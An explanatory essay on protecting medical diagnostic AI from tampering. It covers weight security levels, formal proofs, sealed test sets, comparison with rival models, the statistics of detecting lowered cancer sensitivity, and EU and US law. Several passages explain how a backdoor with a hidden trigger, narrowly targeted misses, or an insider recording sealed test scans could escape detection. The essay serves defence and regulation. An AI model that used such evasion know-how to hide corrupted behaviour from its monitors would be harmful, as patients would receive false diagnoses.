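It is hard to say which level of RAND's security benchmark the leading AI laboratories had reached by 2026 because they do not publish one, as Lisa Thiergart notes in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights. She adds that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, which the benchmark rules out from level 2 upwards. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections meant to stop most thieves, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. These protections are closest to level 3.

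No laboratory is publicly known to have reached level 5. The first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. Nevo, who led the RAND study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not get companies to level 5, although they have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. A medical AI supplier with a few hundred staff would find level 5 even harder to reach.

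### What machine-checked proofs can guarantee

For ordinary software, a mathematical proof can give more assurance than any amount of testing. Engineers specify exactly what a program must do, and a computer checks every step of a proof that the program does it. The proof covers every possible input, not just the ones someone tests. In 2009 researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system. RAND calls for similar proofs about key hardware at its level 5.

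The supplier of a diagnostic AI could prove that its software never loads a model without the required signatures, never attaches one patient's result to another's record, and never changes the threshold for an alert without authorisation. Each proof would rule out one way to change diagnoses without touching the model. The proofs would still assume that the processor works as described and that the specification matches what its designers intended.

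Nobody can write a specification of that kind for "this X-ray shows pneumonia". If an exact rule could turn pixels into correct diagnoses, hospitals would not need the model. Researchers can prove narrower things about some models, for instance that changing every pixel of a particular image by less than a set amount will not change the answer. This rules out some adversarial inputs, but the unchanged answer can still be wrong. If the model's weights were corrupt, even fully proved software would sign a false diagnosis and deliver it to the right patient.

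### Sealed cases and a second opinion from another model

A regulator can look for corrupt weights by keeping a sealed set of scans that the supplier has never seen and whose diagnoses later tests have confirmed, then sending them through the normal route among real patients' scans. This checks the whole path, including the alert threshold, not just the model. But each use exposes the scans to the supplier's computers, where a dishonest insider could record them and make sure the system diagnosed them correctly the next time. The regulator would therefore have to keep replacing them.

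A single score for the set would reveal little, just as medical exams failed to reveal the damage to the language models that Alber and colleagues corrupted. In a set of 500 cancers, a model that missed every cancer in 1% of patients would find only four or five fewer than usual. Comparing answers case by case is much more informative. If the supplier says the model has not changed, and the model has no built-in randomness, even one changed answer needs an explanation. After a genuine update, many answers will change, and the testers would have to work out whether the new errors have something in common.

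Testing a model on sealed cases cannot detect a backdoor with a secret trigger, because none of the scans contains the trigger. Comparing the model's results with those of a second model is more likely to expose it. Abtahi and colleagues propose that hospitals run each scan through the current model, its two previous versions and other suppliers' models, and have radiologists review the cases where they disagree. They describe the scheme as unvalidated and have not assessed its cost.

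With the invented error rates from the earlier comparison, the main system misreads 5% of scans and a rival misreads 7%. If each answer is simply "normal" or "abnormal" and the errors are unrelated, the two systems disagree on 11.3% of scans, or about 310 of the roughly 2,740 readings made each day in the worked example's country. Chance usually moves that number by only about 17, while a hidden fault that spoiled 5% of the main system's readings would raise it to about 420. The health service could notice such a fault within a day, but would need about ten days if it ran the rival on only a tenth of the scans to save money.

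A backdoor that affected 100 patients a year would add fewer than 100 disagreements to an annual total of 113,000, too few to notice in the total. But each affected scan would probably be among the disagreements, since another supplier's model should ignore the trigger. Spending ten minutes on each of the day's 310 disagreements would take about 52 hours, or the work of roughly seven full-time radiologists. A country could employ enough radiologists to do this for mammograms. To catch the backdoor, though, the radiologist reviewing an affected scan would still have to side with the other supplier's model against the system that is usually right.

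Comparing two models fails to reveal a backdoor that both contain, which could happen if they share an underlying model or learned from the same poisoned text. Comparing a model with its own earlier versions can also fail if the poisoning happened before the oldest version compared.

### Waiting for biopsies and later cancers

The most direct check is to compare the AI's answers with whether patients turned out to have the disease. A biopsy usually shows within weeks whether a suspicious mammogram was cancer, but a cancer that the AI missed may be found only when the woman falls ill or attends her next screening, perhaps years later. The hospital also has to save the AI's original answer, because if a doctor caught a tumour that the AI missed, the final diagnosis would be right and the statistics would not show the AI's error.

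Statisticians call the share of cancers that a system finds its sensitivity. Suppose a screening AI has a sensitivity of 90%, and a hidden change lowers it to 88%. A health service that follows the results wants few false alarms and a good chance of noticing a real fall. A common compromise is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. If nothing has changed, the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and if the fall is real, it detects the fall 80% of the time. The number of confirmed cancers it needs is

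n = [(1.645√(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.842√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>))) / (p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)]<sup>2</sup>,

where p<sub>0</sub> is the normal sensitivity and p<sub>1</sub> the lowered one. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the choice of 5% and 80%. For a fall from 0.90 to 0.88, the expression in square brackets is about 38.4, and its square is about 1,470 cancers. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that takes 245,000 screenings.

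Now suppose the attacker leaves 99% of patients alone and makes the system miss every cancer in the other 1%. Overall sensitivity falls only to 0.99 × 90% = 89.1%. Because the formula squares the difference, a fall less than half as large takes nearly five times as many cases to detect, about 7,050 cancers or 1.2 million screenings.

| Hidden change | Confirmed cancers needed | Screenings needed | Time with national data (1,000,000 screenings a year) | Time for one hospital (10,000 a year) |
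|---|---|---|---|---|
| sensitivity falls from 90% to 88% | 1,470 | 245,000 | 3 months | over 24 years |
| every cancer missed in 1% of patients | 7,050 | 1.2 million | 14 months | over 117 years |

The times in the table cover only the screenings, and the wait for missed cancers to come to light is extra.

By the time the national test has enough data to detect each change, the broad one has caused about 29 additional missed cancers and the narrow one about 63. An attacker who harms fewer patients at a time can therefore harm more in total before anyone notices. A backdoor that targets a single person can't be detected from these figures, because the cancer it causes the model to miss can't be distinguished from the model's ordinary errors.

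An advantage of using one system nationwide is that a ministry can pool the results from every hospital, because they all concern the same model. With 100 different systems, each would need its own count. A hospital relying only on its own results would have to wait 24 years for an answer, or even 117, which is too long to be useful. If 100 hospitals each tested their own results, about five would also raise a false alarm by chance, and a hospital with a real problem would be hard to tell from those five. The ministry gains the advantage of pooling only if someone other than the supplier collects the results.

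Pooled data can also expose a narrow change much sooner if the affected patients share a recorded trait, such as their age group or the make of scanner used. A system with 90% sensitivity would miss six cancers in a row by chance only one time in a million, so six straight misses in one group would be alarming even if statisticians were watching thousands of groups. A group containing 1% of patients would have about 60 cancers a year nationally, and would reach six in about five weeks of screening. A single hospital would see one such cancer about every 20 months. The attacker could avoid this check by using a trigger that matches no recorded category, such as a faint pattern in the image.

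Tampering can lower a model's sensitivity, but so can new scanners, younger patients or a careless update. To narrow down the cause, investigators could run the missed cancers through a trusted earlier version of the model. If the old version finds most of them, the fault is probably in the new model, and the approval records show who released it and what data it was trained on. If the old version also misses them, investigators would have to check the scanners, the patients and whether the old version was already corrupted.

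### What European and American law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers most of the attacks described here. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs, including through poisoned data, corrupt pre-trained components and adversarial inputs. Most diagnostic AI that counts as a medical device is high-risk under the Act, but as of December 2026 the article does not yet apply to it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

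Products already on the market by then do not have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. The 2024 Act set a deadline of August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities, which might include some public hospitals. A supplier of any other older system could avoid Article 15 for years by putting off improvements to it.

Article 15 of the AI Act may also be narrowed before it applies. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where other product laws already protect people equally well, so that parts of the Act, including Article 15, need not apply in full. In December 2025, the Commission proposed changing the medical device rules so that the Act would apply to these devices only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The July 2026 regulation made a similar change for machinery but not for medical devices, so the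 Act's requirements remain directly applicable to them for now, as Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess such devices, points out.

The proposal is still under consideration. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position in early December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members would also lose work if the law required fewer independent tests.

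The EU's medical device rules, which have applied since 2021, already require suppliers to protect their products against unauthorised access. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* (Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the rules and official advice on AI that reads medical images. It found that the law accepts a wide range of technical measures of varying effectiveness, and that existing technology cannot adequately protect against malicious changes to data. A supplier could therefore comply fully and still have a vulnerable model. However, the law also requires suppliers to monitor their products after sale.

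The 2026 regulation also dropped a planned compulsory template for that monitoring. The Commission will instead publish a voluntary template by September 2027. This gives suppliers flexibility, but if each records missed cancers in its own way, a ministry will find it harder to combine the figures.

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since 29 March 2023 to new applications for "cyber devices", meaning medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Makers must plan how to find and fix security flaws, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and list each device's software components. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how to comply in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026).

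The FDA issued the current version of this guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing one from June 2025 mainly to match new rules on quality management. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA issued the revision under a category meant for minor changes. The guidance applies to AI and cloud services, and its security objectives include integrity and availability. It is not binding, so makers can satisfy the law in other ways. The FDA also acknowledges in the guidance that no device can be completely secure.

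Section 524B applies only to software that is legally a medical device. American law exempts some programs that give clinicians information they can check for themselves, but not programs that analyse medical images. A chatbot that half the country's doctors consult could therefore be exempt, even though a mammogram reader used in ten hospitals is covered.

Neither Article 15 nor section 524B treats nationwide dependence on one product as a separate risk. The FDA comes close by asking makers how they would prevent an attack from harming many patients at once, but it assesses each device together with the networks and update servers it connects to, without considering how much of the country's diagnosis depends on that device. The EU's AI Act does consider how widely the most capable general-purpose models are used, and their makers have had extra security duties since August 2025. A specialised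 mammogram reader is not a general-purpose model, so its supplier has much the same duties whether the product reads 1% of a country's mammograms or all of them.
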